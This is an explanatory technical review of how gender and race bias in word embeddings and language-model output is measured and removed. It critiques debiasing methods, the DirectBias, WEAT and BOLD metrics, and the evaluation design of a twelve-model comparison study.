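The tests show that one can reconstruct a word's old leaning from the rest of its vector, but they don't quite show that the rest of the vector is stereotyped. The most female-leaning words included *petite*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male-leaning included *rookie*, *hero* and *training camp*. Words about clothing and words about sport would probably form separate clusters even in a text with no gender associations. The classifier test also covers only the most extreme fifth of the Google News vocabulary.

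George, Chew and Needell (2023) make a similar objection in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. They argue that 50% is not obviously the right target, because nobody knows how widely stereotyped words ought to be scattered. A word's stereotype isn't arbitrary, so one can partly guess it from the word's legitimate meaning. But they agree with Gonen and Goldberg that people overestimate the success of debiasing when they measure it with the same words they used to debias the vectors.

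George and colleagues prefer to test for particular stereotyped associations between neutral words, and they explain how these arise. Suppose a text describes engineers as handsome three times as often when they are men, and two thirds of its engineers are men. With equal numbers of men and women, *handsome* would occur with *engineer* 6/7 as often. The other seventh of the association comes from the gender imbalance, and it affects the vectors even if *engineer* is equally close to *he* and *she*. In their example, a correction should therefore reduce the association by a seventh, not eliminate it.

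### How much has to go before the labels disappear?

More careful linear methods still leave gender information in the vectors. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tested LEACE, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to identify gender. After LEACE was applied to GloVe vectors, a nonlinear classifier could still tell female-leaning words from male-leaning ones 96.3% of the time. Their own method keeps a chosen number of dimensions and makes the female, male and neutral groups overlap as closely as possible. With this method, the classifier's accuracy was 80.6% when 250 of the 300 dimensions were kept and 51.8%, close to chance, when 125 were kept. The vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.70 in the original to 0.64 with 125 dimensions.

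The labels here also came from projections onto a gender direction, so George and colleagues' objection applies. Still, a single direction doesn't contain all the information that predicts a word's gender leaning.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) explain in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that linear methods are guaranteed to work only against linear classifiers. Their nonlinear method trains a network to rebuild each vector from a gender-free version plus a gender label. After they applied it to BERT vectors of online biographies, a classifier correctly guessed the person's gender about 56% of the time, close to chance for that dataset, and the occupation about 74% of the time. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests of unedited BERT vectors from the same collection, the figures were 99% and 80%.

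The guarantee for this method assumes that gender is statistically independent of all the other information worth keeping. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if it isn't, no method can fully remove gender and still preserve all of that information. Occupation is correlated with gender wherever women and men do different jobs, so it may be impossible to remove some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered without also losing information about the jobs.

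### What subtraction does guarantee

Subtraction has a mathematical defence, but its scope is limited. Ethayarajh and colleagues begin with the table of word co-occurrence statistics that training approximates. They call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair x and y, such as *she* and *he*, if the table has the same entry for w with x as for w with y. As in their derivation of RIPA, if training is perfect, these entries equal the dot products of w with the context vectors x_c and y_c, which they assume to be λ times the word vectors of x and y.

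Now remove from w its component in the span of the pair differences, which contains every direction one can make by scaling and adding those differences. The result, w_d, is perpendicular to each difference, so

w_d · (x_c - y_c) = λ w_d · (x - y) = 0

The two entries are therefore equal for every pair on the list. In this sense, removing the span is equivalent to training on a text in which the two words of each pair are interchangeable. The proof has several conditions:

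- Training reproduces the co-occurrence table without error.
- The context vectors are proportional to the word vectors.
- Nobody has scaled the vectors to length 1 first.
- The evaluator removes the whole span, which can have ten dimensions for ten pairs, and not just the first principal component.

Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it breaks the last two conditions, and real training never meets the first exactly.

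Ethayarajh and colleagues answer Gonen and Goldberg by noting that the theorem covers only the pairs on the list. Removing the difference between *woman* and *man* does not guarantee removing the difference between *policewoman* and *policeman*, which may point in another direction, so it is unsurprising that words still cluster by gender. The remaining difference could be large. Suppose ten pair differences of equal length all had cosines of 0.5 with each other, which is the average for the original ten in Google News. Removing the shared direction of nine of them would then remove only 45% of the squared length of the tenth. Removing the whole span of the nine would remove no more in this symmetrical case.

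A longer list of pairs wouldn't fully answer Gonen and Goldberg either. The theorem defines bias as a difference between a word's associations with x and with y. In a text, *nurse* can appear equally often near *she* and *he* but still appear mostly near *receptionist* and *caregiver*. *Nurse* would then be unbiased by the theorem's definition, but might still be biased by the neighbour test.

### Removing one component after another

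Kresin and colleagues studied the subtraction in GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. They calculated the principal components of the gender pair differences and removed the first, then the first two, and so on. In a second experiment they removed each component on its own. After each removal they measured DirectBias, WEAT, the average distance the vectors had moved, and the share of each word's nearest neighbours that stayed the same.

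Removing the first component brought DirectBias close to zero in all three embeddings, and it stayed there as more were removed. Removing any later component on its own had a negligible effect on DirectBias. WEAT fell more slowly and irregularly, sometimes rising as more components were removed. The vectors moved further with each removal, and overall they kept fewer of their original neighbours.

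Kresin and colleagues take the collapse as strong support for the idea that direct gender bias lies mostly in one direction. But if g is the first component, as their results suggest, the collapse is the same one-line subtraction as in hard debiasing. The second experiment adds nothing, because principal components are perpendicular to each other. Removing the second component, u₂, leaves the projection onto the first, u₁, exactly as it was:

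(w - (w · u₂)u₂) · u₁ = w · u₁

These results would have been the same if gender had been spread evenly over fifty directions. The vectors' growing distance from their original positions is also guaranteed, since removing another component can never reduce it.

The variance figures are better evidence, but they are mixed. The first component accounts for about 48% of the variance in the pair differences, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. One direction dominates, but about half the variation lies outside it. WEAT's behaviour wasn't guaranteed in advance either, because it adds up contributions from all directions. These can have opposite signs, so removing one component can raise the total. The WEAT score changes irregularly, which suggests that the associations it measures aren't concentrated in the first component.

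The loss of neighbours is harder to interpret because successful debiasing should also change some neighbours, for instance by moving *receptionist* away from *softball*. Kresin and colleagues treat the loss as damage to the embedding, and much of it probably is, but their measure doesn't separate the harmful changes from the intended ones. A fairer test of the one-direction idea would be to find g from some of the gender pairs, remove it, and use the other pairs to measure what remains.

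### Different tests, different verdicts

In *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023) applied hard and soft debiasing to word2vec, GloVe and FastText vectors and compared four measures of bias. WEAT scores mostly improved. In word2vec, hard debiasing reduced the association of science and arts with gender from 0.90 to 0.00, but for words about men's and women's roles it reduced the association only from 1.83 to 0.74. A second test, which checks whether female and male words rank other words in the same order of similarity, also improved in most cases. A third, based on how negative a classifier rates the words, improved less and sometimes got worse.

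The fourth test picks, from four word pairs, the one whose difference is most similar to *he* minus *she*. One pair is gendered by definition and is the correct answer, one is a stereotype, and two are irrelevant. After hard debiasing of word2vec, the test picked the stereotype slightly less often (11.6%, down from 13.4%), but it also picked the correct pair less often (79.5%, down from 82.6%) and irrelevant pairs more often (8.9%, up from 3.9%). Fersini and colleagues read the fall in correct answers as a sign of remaining bias. Since the errors shifted towards irrelevant pairs such as *flour* and *sugar*, it seems at least as likely that debiasing damaged the gender information that users want to keep.

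Even with a single test, the bias can seem to be gone or mostly intact depending on the word lists. Dawkins used a version of WEAT to measure how much more closely adjectives like *lovely* and *hysterical* associate with female words than with male words. Hard debiasing of GloVe vectors reduced the difference from 0.069 to practically zero when these were explicit words like *she* and *he*, but only from 0.064 to 0.047 when they were stereotyped occupations like *nurse* and *doctor*.

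Dawkins also tested a program that uses the vectors to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test uses sentences such as "The doctor hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed", and measures how much better the program does when the right answer fits a stereotype. Dawkins's own test, SoWinoBias, has no gendered words, as in "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful". Besides hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, Dawkins tried RAN, which pushes apart words that are close because of gender, and INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to recognise gender and removes the direction it uses.

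| Vectors | Clusters that match original leanings | Nonlinear classifier | WinoBias gap, points | SoWinoBias gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 99.8% | 100% | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Hard-debiased | 79.0% | 94.6% | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.3% | 99.4% | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| RAN | 80.4% | 96.0% | 19.6 | 10.2 |
| INLP | 57.1% | 74.8% | 10.0 | 22.4 |

INLP hides the old leanings best but has the largest gap on SoWinoBias. GN-GloVe does best on WinoBias, although a classifier can recover nearly all the labels from its vectors. The program also used contextual vectors, which Dawkins left unedited, so the gaps don't depend on the static vectors alone. For the hard-debiased vectors, retraining the program on text with the gendered words swapped shrank the WinoBias gap to 2.1 points but widened the SoWinoBias gap to 27.0, so the two tests disagreed even more.

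These results count against DirectBias as a test of debiasing, but they don't show that clustering or classifier accuracy is a better test. Dawkins points out that nobody has yet found a practical task that requires the words' original gender leanings to be unrecoverable.

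## What does the score show when vectors are trained on a model's output?

The embeddings so far were trained mostly on text written by people, but the procedure works equally well on text written by a language model. An evaluator collects many of the model's answers, trains a new word embedding on only those answers, and calculates DirectBias. Repeating this for several models gives each one a score, and the scores appear to rank the models by gender bias.

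The new embedding is trained only on the language model's answers and doesn't use the model's internal vectors. The score therefore describes which words tend to appear together in one collection of answers to one set of prompts. This lets the method work on closed models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the score also depends on anything that shapes the collection, such as the choice of prompts or a limit on answer length.

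Researchers have compared groups of people in the same way, using a separate embedding for each group. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) trained an embedding on tweets from each US state and each of 99 countries, then compared the embeddings' gender leanings with 5 American and 18 international statistics on gender gaps. Some of the leanings correlated with the gaps. The statistics provided an outside check that the leanings were meaningful, which a comparison of language models lacks unless the evaluator builds one.

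### Twelve models, three million texts

Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, applied the method to 12 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-pro-1.5, Gemma-7B, DBRX, two versions of Llama 3, two of WizardLM-2 and three models from Mistral. These models date from 2022 to 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are historical. The design is still worth examining closely because it is easy to copy.

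Smith and colleagues gave each model 5,015 prompts, 50 times each, which produced 250,750 texts per model and about 3 million in all. Fifteen of the prompts were essay questions from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by school students, and the rest were instructions from Stanford's Alpaca project. For comparison, the researchers added about 25,000 human essays on the 15 essay questions.

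They trained a 50-dimensional CBOW embedding on each collection, with a window of five words and a minimum count of 1, which kept every word. They compared the new embeddings' answers to some analogy puzzles with those from the original word2vec vectors, but don't report how the new embeddings did.

The gender direction is the average of ten vector differences, each male minus female, so a positive cosine indicates a male association. Taking the mean avoids the problems of PCA. The printed list of pairs includes *man* with *women* and *male* with *femal*, which are probably typing errors in the list only. If the program used them as printed, the first pair mixes number with gender, and the second depends on a misspelling that, with a minimum count of 1, would be in the vocabulary if it occurred even once.

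The neutral list had 50 words, mostly for occupations and roles, such as *nurse*, *manager* and *leader*. Smith and colleagues calculated DirectBias with c = 1, and also the signed average of the cosines. They then did the same with a race direction. They report the following:

- DirectBias for gender was "relatively similar" in all the collections.
- DirectBias for race was highest for the human essays, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
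- On the signed averages, the human essays fell on the white and male side, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the white and female side. Smith and colleagues take this to mean that the two GPT models "lean more towards feminist viewpoints".
- Gemma-7B and Gemini-pro-1.5 were close to zero on both signed averages, which Smith and colleagues call the most balanced result.

They publish the scores as charts, without the numbers behind them.

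The paper's summaries don't quite fit these findings. The introduction says GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have "a stronger tendency toward gender and racial bias", yet the gender scores were similar for all models. The introduction may be treating the one-sided female lean as the bias, but by that standard the human essays, which lean the other way, are biased too. The summary of the bias results also says that the GPT models associate leadership with white men, but the paper's example, in which *leader* and *manager* lean white and male, comes from DBRX.

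### Are similar scores similar biases?

The score expected by chance in 50 dimensions is about 0.11. If all 12 models scored near that, their similarity would be a product of the geometry and would not be evidence about the models. If they all scored 0.25, the similarity would be a real finding. Smith and colleagues call the scores similar but don't compare them with a chance level, so the result could be either.

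They also give no margins of error and don't mention repeating the training. With 50 unrelated words in 50 dimensions, chance alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about 0.017, so two embeddings with no gender content could differ by 0.03.

The signed average is noisier than it looks. With 50 independent words, its standard error around zero would be 0.02. But occupation words have similar vectors, so their chance leanings tend to add up instead of cancelling. Let r be the average cosine between two different neutral words. For a random direction in d dimensions and n neutral words, the standard error of the signed average is

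√[(1/n + (1 - 1/n) r) / d]

If r is 0.3, this is 0.08, four times the figure for independent words. A whole list of occupations can then fall clearly on the female side of an arbitrary direction. The embedding's common vector can push the list the same way, so the signed average needs to be compared with that of ordinary words of similar frequency. If *table* and *window* lean female in the GPT-4 embedding about as much as the occupations do, little of the lean is specific to occupations.

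### From a female lean to a "feminist viewpoint"

If the female lean of the GPT texts is real, the words on the neutral list occur in contexts more like those of *she* and *mother* than those of *he* and *father*. Feminism is a set of views about how society treats women and should treat them, and a text can put occupations near female words without containing any such view.

The simplest cause of a female signed average would be a large number of female characters. Spillner, in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked ChatGPT for short stories about people with given occupations. In occupations that people associate with women, almost all the characters were female, far more than would be expected from human stereotypes. Doctors were mostly female too, while some occupations that people associate with men, particularly blue-collar ones, remained male. An embedding trained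 on such stories could well have a female signed average, partly because of the female doctors and partly because of the stereotype that makes nearly every hairdresser a woman.

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) paired human stories with GPT-3.5 stories written to the same prompts. In both sets, descriptions of female protagonists focused more on appearance and less on intellect than those of male protagonists. Smith and colleagues attribute feminist leanings to GPT-3.5 and one other model. Their measurement can't distinguish a text that portrays women as doctors from one that dwells on women's looks, since both bring female words into more contexts.

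### From zero to "balanced"

The inference about Gemma-7B and Gemini-pro-1.5 is weaker still, because opposite leanings cancel in a signed average. If these models had about the same DirectBias as the others and a signed average near zero, their neutral words must lean both ways in roughly equal amounts. We would expect this pattern from a conventional stereotype, with *nurse* on one side and *manager* on the other. Smith and colleagues report that *nurse* leans Black and female in the Gemini embedding.

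A model with the same DirectBias as a "balanced" model but a strong female lean has most of its occupations on the female side, so its text may contrast women's jobs and men's jobs less. On these figures, the "balanced" models could be the more stereotyped ones. Only the 50 separate cosines can settle whether they are, and it would help to compare those cosines with how people rate the same occupations.

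### What the race direction measures

The race scores have all these problems, and several words on the race list also have other meanings. *White* and *black* are colours, so a language model that writes recipes, product descriptions and decorating advice will use *white* near *wine*, *paint* and *rice*. The embedding merges all these uses into one vector. The list also includes *native* and *minority*, which appear in phrases such as *native plants* and *a minority of voters*.

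*White* appears in five of the ten pairs, so it has a weight of 0.5 in the average. No other word has a weight above 0.2. The race direction therefore depends heavily on how each collection uses one ambiguous word. If GPT-4 wrote more about interior design than Gemma-7B, that alone could change its score.

Other words on the list, such as *anglo* and *afro*, are probably very rare in answers to everyday instructions, and even rarer in essays on 15 questions. The vector of a word that occurs once or twice hardly moves from its random starting point. Such vectors have little effect on the mean difference because they tend to be short. A rare word on the neutral list matters more, because DirectBias gives its chance similarity to the bias direction the same weight as any other word's similarity. Keeping rare words in the vocabulary is otherwise fairly harmless, since few of them are on any of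 the lists.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the model

The human essays and the model answers differ in topic. People wrote about 1,700 essays on each of 15 questions, while the models answered 5,015 prompts. A program that used only word counts could pick out the human essays almost perfectly (an F-score of 0.99 out of 1), perhaps partly because so many of them are on the same few topics. One can't tell whether the male lean of the human essays comes from human authorship, the students' age or the questions. Using only the models' answers to the same 15 questions would leave 750 texts per model, far too few to train an embedding.

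All 12 models had the same prompts, so comparisons between them are more reliable, but their settings for generating text differed. A lower temperature makes the program favour the most likely next word more strongly. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities together reach p. The caps on output length are counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Length cap, tokens | Signed averages |
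|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 250 | White, female |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | None listed | White, female |
| Gemini-pro-1.5 | 1.0 | 0.95 | None listed | Near zero |
| Gemma-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 512 | Near zero |
| WizardLM-2-7B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 512 | Not singled out |
| The other seven | 0.7 | 0.9 | 512 | Not singled out |

The four models that Smith and colleagues single out are the only ones with a top-p above 0.9, and the two "balanced" ones are the only ones with a temperature of 1.0. These settings may have caused the results, but the pairs also come from different companies, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

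Lower temperature and top-p settings could plausibly strengthen the measured association by making the less likely pronoun rarer. If a model gives *he* a probability of 92% and *she* 8% after "The plumber said that", then at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0 or 0.95, about 8% of the plumbers will be women. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cuts this to about 3%. Adding a top-p of 0.9 removes *she*, because *he* alone accounts for more than 90%. The text would then have no female plumbers, and vectors trained on it would show a stronger association between *plumber* and men.

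The length cap could also matter. A limit of 250 tokens ends an English text after roughly 190 words, which could cut off pronouns in a story that introduces a character by occupation early and uses pronouns mostly later. But the list of settings may contain errors. GPT-4 has the shortest cap, yet Smith and colleagues estimate that its texts took the longest to read, so it is hard to know how much the cap affected them. The top-p of 0.0 listed for WizardLM-2-7B, taken literally, would make the 50 answers to each prompt practically identical.

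### Fifty answers to the same question

A model's answers to the same prompt resemble each other even at ordinary settings. Smith and colleagues found that texts from one model were more alike than human texts on the same question. Among the models, WizardLM-2-8x22B produced the most similar texts and GPT-4 the least similar. If a prompt asks for a story about a woman who becomes an engineer, 50 answers add 50 female engineers to the collection because the prompt's author chose that character.

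A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the cost. With N texts, m answers per prompt and a correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt, the collection carries about as much information as

N / (1 + (m - 1) ρ)

independent texts. For 250,750 texts with 50 answers per prompt, that is about 42,500 if ρ is 0.1 and about 9,800 if ρ is 0.5. The relevant correlation is in whatever drives the score, such as the gender of the engineer, and nobody has measured it here. It presumably differs between models, so equal numbers of texts don't give equally precise scores.

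### How much the type of text matters

*BhashaKritika* (2025), a project on Indian languages, shows how much a bias score can vary with the type of text. Researchers at the Indian company Krutrim used language models to generate about 540 billion tokens of training text. To check the Hindi part for bias, they trained new FastText vectors on a million samples of each style and applied WEAT, with career and family words as targets and male and female words as attributes.

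The gender effect was 0.92 for how-to articles, 1.06 for blog posts, 1.15 for articles written in the voice of an invented person, 1.17 for textbooks, 1.21 for both Reddit-style posts and translations, and 1.58 for stories. The gap between how-to articles and stories is 0.66, a third of WEAT's maximum of 2. Stories are about people, so they offer more chances to link gender with work and home. Two language models could differ by as much just because one answers an open-ended prompt with a story and the other with a list of tips.

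The score levels are somewhat suspect. The family words include *housewife* and *motherhood*, which are female by definition. Hindi uses the same pronoun for *he* and *she*, so it appears on both sides of the list of gendered words and cancels out. The Hindi words for *his* and *her* in the list agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so that pair partly measures grammar. But all seven styles share these flaws, so they can't easily explain why stories score so much higher than how-to articles.

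*BhashaKritika* also includes the kind of matched comparison that Smith and colleagues lack, with scores for web documents and for the texts that models generated from them. The effect was smaller in the generated texts, falling from 1.43 to 1.14 for religion, from 1.11 to 0.71 for caste and from 1.46 to 1.29 for skin colour. The paper gives no figures for gender. The generated texts were on average more than twice as long as the Indian-language documents they came from, so the two sets may still have differed in the amount of text.

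The religion scores also give a rough idea of how much such figures vary. For Hindi text in textbook style, the researchers report effects of 1.30, 1.34 and 1.14 in different places, apparently from different samples. When they replaced about 20 stereotyped passages for each target word with passages that reversed the stereotype and retrained the vectors, the effect fell from 1.34 to 1.29. They conclude that the method works and can be scaled up. That may be true, but the drop of 0.05 is only a quarter of the spread among the three reported figures.

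### What one can compare across embeddings

Separately trained embeddings have unrelated axes, so subtracting a word's vector in one from its vector in another is meaningless. To compare vectors directly, Du and colleagues first had to rotate one embedding to match the other as closely as possible. DirectBias doesn't need this step because the gender direction is computed within each embedding, and rotating all of an embedding's vectors together leaves the cosines between them unchanged.

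Cosines can still be generally larger in one embedding than in another. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), which measures gender associations in 12 ready-made models, avoids this problem by comparing words only within each model, for example by sorting them into ten equal groups. The same approach suits newly trained embeddings. A difference in rank, such as *nurse* being the third most female of 50 occupations in one model's text and the twentieth in another's, is easier to interpret than a difference between cosines of 0.21 and 0.17. However, rankings need enough dimensions to be stable. Mirzaev and colleagues found stable rankings in embeddings with 128 or more dimensions, and Smith and colleagues used 50.

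Ranking models by their overall scores can also be informative if the algorithm, dimensions, word lists, prompts and amount of text are the same for all of them. The geometric part of the score should then be about the same for every model, so a large and repeatable difference would have to come from the texts.

### A sounder design

Every model, and any human writers, should answer the same prompts. Collections in which people have answered thousands of prompts, such as the Reddit stories behind *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, make this practical. The prompts should leave the gender of the people in them open, or the score will partly measure the prompts. Adding more prompts is also better than collecting more answers to each one. With ρ at 0.5, 250,000 answers spread over 25,000 prompts are equivalent to about 45,000 independent texts, while the same number spread over 5,000 prompts are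 equivalent to fewer than 10,000.

The evaluator should use the same temperature and top-p for every model, remove near-identical answers, cut the rest to a common length and take an equal number of words per prompt from each model. Models that write long answers will lose more text to the cutting. If the evaluator wants to compare the models as people use them, default settings and natural lengths are a reasonable choice, but the score will then reflect the settings and answer lengths as well as the model.

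Before training, one should count how often each defining and neutral word occurs in each collection, and drop any word that is rare in one collection from the word lists for all of them. Otherwise the models end up with different gender directions or different neutral lists. Singular pairs such as *boy* and *girl* are a safer choice than plural ones, because Du and colleagues found that they gave more consistent scores across random seeds.

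The evaluator should then train several embeddings per model with different seeds. Du and colleagues found good consistency across seeds, but they used larger corpora, with 137 to 527 million tokens each by their count. Smith and colleagues list an average length of about 200 words. If that figure refers to the answers, each of their models produced only about 50 million words.

To measure how much the score depends on the choice of prompts, the evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each drawn prompt together, retrains the vectors and recalculates the score, perhaps 200 times. Retraining without redrawing the prompts doesn't measure this dependence. Drawing individual texts instead of prompts would count 50 versions of the same story as independent evidence and make the margin of error far too small. Each draw should use the same prompts for every model,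 so that the evaluator can calculate the difference between two models directly and see how often it changes sign. Small embeddings train in minutes, so this many repetitions are practical.

Each embedding also needs its own random-pairs baseline, using words about as frequent as those in the real pairs. The number of random sets limits how small a p-value can be. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tests job advertisements written by language models, uses 2,000 random rearrangements and reports several p-values of 0.0005, which is practically the lowest possible with that number.

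Two further tests show whether the procedure can detect a difference between models. The first splits one model's answers into two halves by prompt and scores each half as if it came from a separate model. A gap between two real models isn't worth reporting unless it is larger than the gap between these halves. The second adds a known bias, for instance by changing *she* to *he* in a tenth of the passages about engineers, then in a fifth, and so on, retraining the vectors each time. The smallest change that moves the score by more than its margin of error is the smallest difference between models that the method can detect.

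## What does it show when generated text is scored with ready-made vectors?

An evaluator can score a language model's answers with one fixed, existing embedding instead of training new vectors on them. Each word's score is the cosine between its vector and the gender direction, and a formula combines the word scores into one score for the text. This works on a single sentence. Because the evaluator uses the same vectors for every language model, differences in dimension or random seed can't make one model look more biased than another.

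DirectBias averages over a chosen list of gender-neutral words, which excludes words like *she* and *king*. A score for generated text uses whatever words the model wrote, and the openly gendered ones affect it most. The text score also keeps the sign of each cosine, which DirectBias discards, so it can distinguish text that leans male from text that leans female.

### BOLD and its gender scores

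*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and later work mostly follows it. Its dataset contains 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia for language models to continue. The gender scores apply to the 10,195 openings about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who". The models tested were GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, which writes in a style that the user picks with a control code. The formulas are still in use, although the results are now dated.

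Each word i in a text gets the score

b_i = cos(w_i, *she* - *he*)

so positive scores are female and negative ones male. The vectors are word2vec vectors after hard debiasing, which Dhamala and colleagues chose so that the embedding's own stereotypes about professions would not affect the result. They also replaced the names of professions with "XYZ" before scoring.

Most words in any text are neutral, so a plain average would pull nearly every text towards zero. Dhamala and colleagues therefore propose two other ways of combining the scores. Gender-Wavg weights each word's score by its own size:

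Gender-Wavg = Σ sgn(b_i) b_i² / Σ |b_i|

where sgn(b_i) is 1 for a positive score and -1 for a negative one. Gender-Max is simply the score of the most gendered word, with its sign. With either formula, a text counts as female at 0.25 or above, as male at -0.25 or below, and otherwise as neutral. Dhamala and colleagues set these thresholds by trying the formulas on a few texts whose gender they knew.

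Suppose a text has nine words with a score of 0.02 and one with a score of 0.60. The plain mean is 0.078, so the text would count as neutral. Gender-Wavg is (9 × 0.0004 + 0.36) / (0.18 + 0.60), or about 0.47, and Gender-Max is 0.60, so the text counts as female by both measures.

For comparison, Dhamala and colleagues also counted words. They used nine male words, such as *he*, *his* and *boys*, and the nine matching female ones, and labelled each text male or female according to which kind appeared more often.

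### Longer texts

The absolute value of Gender-Wavg can fall as a text gets longer, while that of Gender-Max can only stay the same or rise. If the text in the example had 46 neutral words instead of nine, Gender-Wavg would fall just below 0.25 and the label would change to neutral, although the text would still contain the same female word.

Gender-Max can mislabel texts that mention both women and men. For vectors of length 1, the dot product of *she* with *she* - *he* is 1 - cos(*she*, *he*), and the dot product of *he* is the negative of that, so the two words tie exactly in absolute value. If they are the most gendered words in a text with ten uses of *he* and one of *she*, the label depends on rounding or on which word the program keeps. Gender-Wavg would correctly label the text male.

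These problems were small in BOLD, where the texts were short (BERT's were limited to 15 tokens). Current models often write hundreds of words, so an evaluator who reuses the formulas should set new thresholds or score each sentence separately.

### What the scores found

Gender-Max labelled only 6.57% of the profession texts male or female. Among GPT-2's 4,153 texts on science and technology, it labelled 146 male and 19 female, compared with 127 and 17 for word counting. Texts on healthcare and medicine leaned female under all three measures, both for every model and for the original Wikipedia sentences. Gender-Max labelled 43 of GPT-2's texts on that topic male and 68 female.

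Whether GPT-2 exaggerates the pattern in Wikipedia depends on whether we compare the number of gendered texts or the ratio of male to female texts. On science and technology, Wikipedia's own sentences gave 66 male and 10 female texts. GPT-2 wrote more than twice as many gendered texts, but its ratio of male to female texts (7.7) was close to Wikipedia's (6.6). The difference between the ratios could easily be chance, because Wikipedia had only 10 female texts.

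To compare the models overall, Dhamala and colleagues averaged the male-to-female ratios of four groups of professions. The table shows these averages beside the ratios calculated from the totals of their published counts.

| Source | Texts labelled male or female, Gender-Max | Average of the four ratios, Gender-Max | Ratio of total counts, Gender-Max | Ratio of total counts, word counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
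| Wikipedia | 4.3% | 2.29 | 1.41 | 1.69 |
| BERT | 5.5% | 1.25 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| GPT-2 | 9.1% | 3.18 | 2.18 | 2.31 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 9.0% | 2.94 | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| CTRL, opinion style | 6.6% | 1.85 | 1.41 | 1.69 |
| CTRL, thought style | 4.9% | 2.15 | 1.81 | 2.22 |

Averaging male-to-female ratios skews the result towards male. If one group has two male texts for each female one and another has the reverse, the average ratio is 1.25, not 1. The very high ratios for science and technology also dominate the average. CTRL's thought style is slightly less male than Wikipedia by the average, but clearly more male by the total counts. According to the paper's summary, most of the models show more social bias than Wikipedia in every domain, but for professions the paper's average supports this only for GPT-2 and for CTRL's Wikipedia style.

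*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), a study of smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, also used Gender-Max on BOLD's profession prompts. It avoids the lopsided average by dividing the smaller of the two counts by the larger, so a score of 1 means equal numbers. GPT-2 would score 0.13 on science and technology and 0.63 on healthcare. The ratio treats a skew toward either gender the same way, but it doesn't show which gender is more frequent.

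The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a version of Gender-Wavg that sums over the words in all the texts before dividing. A model that described every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman could then score zero, because the two kinds of text would cancel each other out. Scoring each profession separately avoids this.

### Why the scores resemble word counting

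Dhamala and colleagues wanted their formulas to detect words that are only indirectly related to gender, which counting misses, but the debiased vectors they chose largely prevent this. If the debiasing equalised *she* and *he*, neutral words like *sewing* and *football* score exactly zero, and only words that the debiasing exempted as gender-specific can have a nonzero score.

Gender-Max is therefore close to a word count that uses a list of more than a thousand entries instead of 18. It can detect *king*, *beard* and *actress*, but it can't detect most stereotypes. To justify the formulas, Dhamala and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that the direction between *she* and *he* sorts words much as people do. But Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this before debiasing, and debiasing necessarily removes that agreement for stereotyped words.

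The longer list changes some results. For BERT's texts on arts and entertainment, Gender-Max labeled more texts female than male (153 to 133), while counting labeled more male than female (104 to 68). A likely reason is that the short list lacks words like *actress*.

The debiased vectors also give no weight to gender cues that readers notice in seemingly neutral words. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that people reliably associate physical descriptions worded this way with one gender. A model could describe all its engineers in words that readers take as male, and Gender-Max would score the texts as neutral as long as they contained no gender-specific words.

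### Agreement with human readers

Dhamala and colleagues checked the labels on 1,020 texts about professions. They had at least three crowd workers mark each text as male, female or neutral, and used the majority label.

| Measure | Rank correlation with readers | Accuracy | Female texts labelled correctly | Neutral texts labelled correctly | Male texts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
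| Gender-Max | 0.91 | 91.3% | 97.0% | 76.6% | 93.8% |
| Gender-Wavg | 0.92 | 89.0% | 92.8% | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| Word counting | 0.88 | 84.7% | 81.7% | 92.5% | 83.3% |

The formulas detect more of the gendered texts, while counting misclassifies fewer of the neutral ones. Which method is better overall depends on the share of neutral texts, and this sample had unusually few. The figures in the table imply that readers judged only about a fifth of the 1,020 texts neutral, whereas Gender-Max classified more than 93% of the full collection as neutral.

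The neutral texts in the sample must also have been harder to label than most. Gender-Max mislabelled 23% of them, and at that rate it would have labelled far more than 6.57% of the collection male or female. Dhamala and colleagues note that the sample's scores covered the whole possible range, which would explain the difference.

The 91% accuracy therefore doesn't apply to ordinary output. Suppose that 5% of a model's texts are gendered, and that a measure correctly labels 95% of those but mislabels 2% of the neutral ones as male or female. It would label about 98% of all the texts correctly, yet 29% of its male and female labels would be wrong. An evaluator who compares counts of these labels needs to know the error rate on a random sample of the texts being evaluated.

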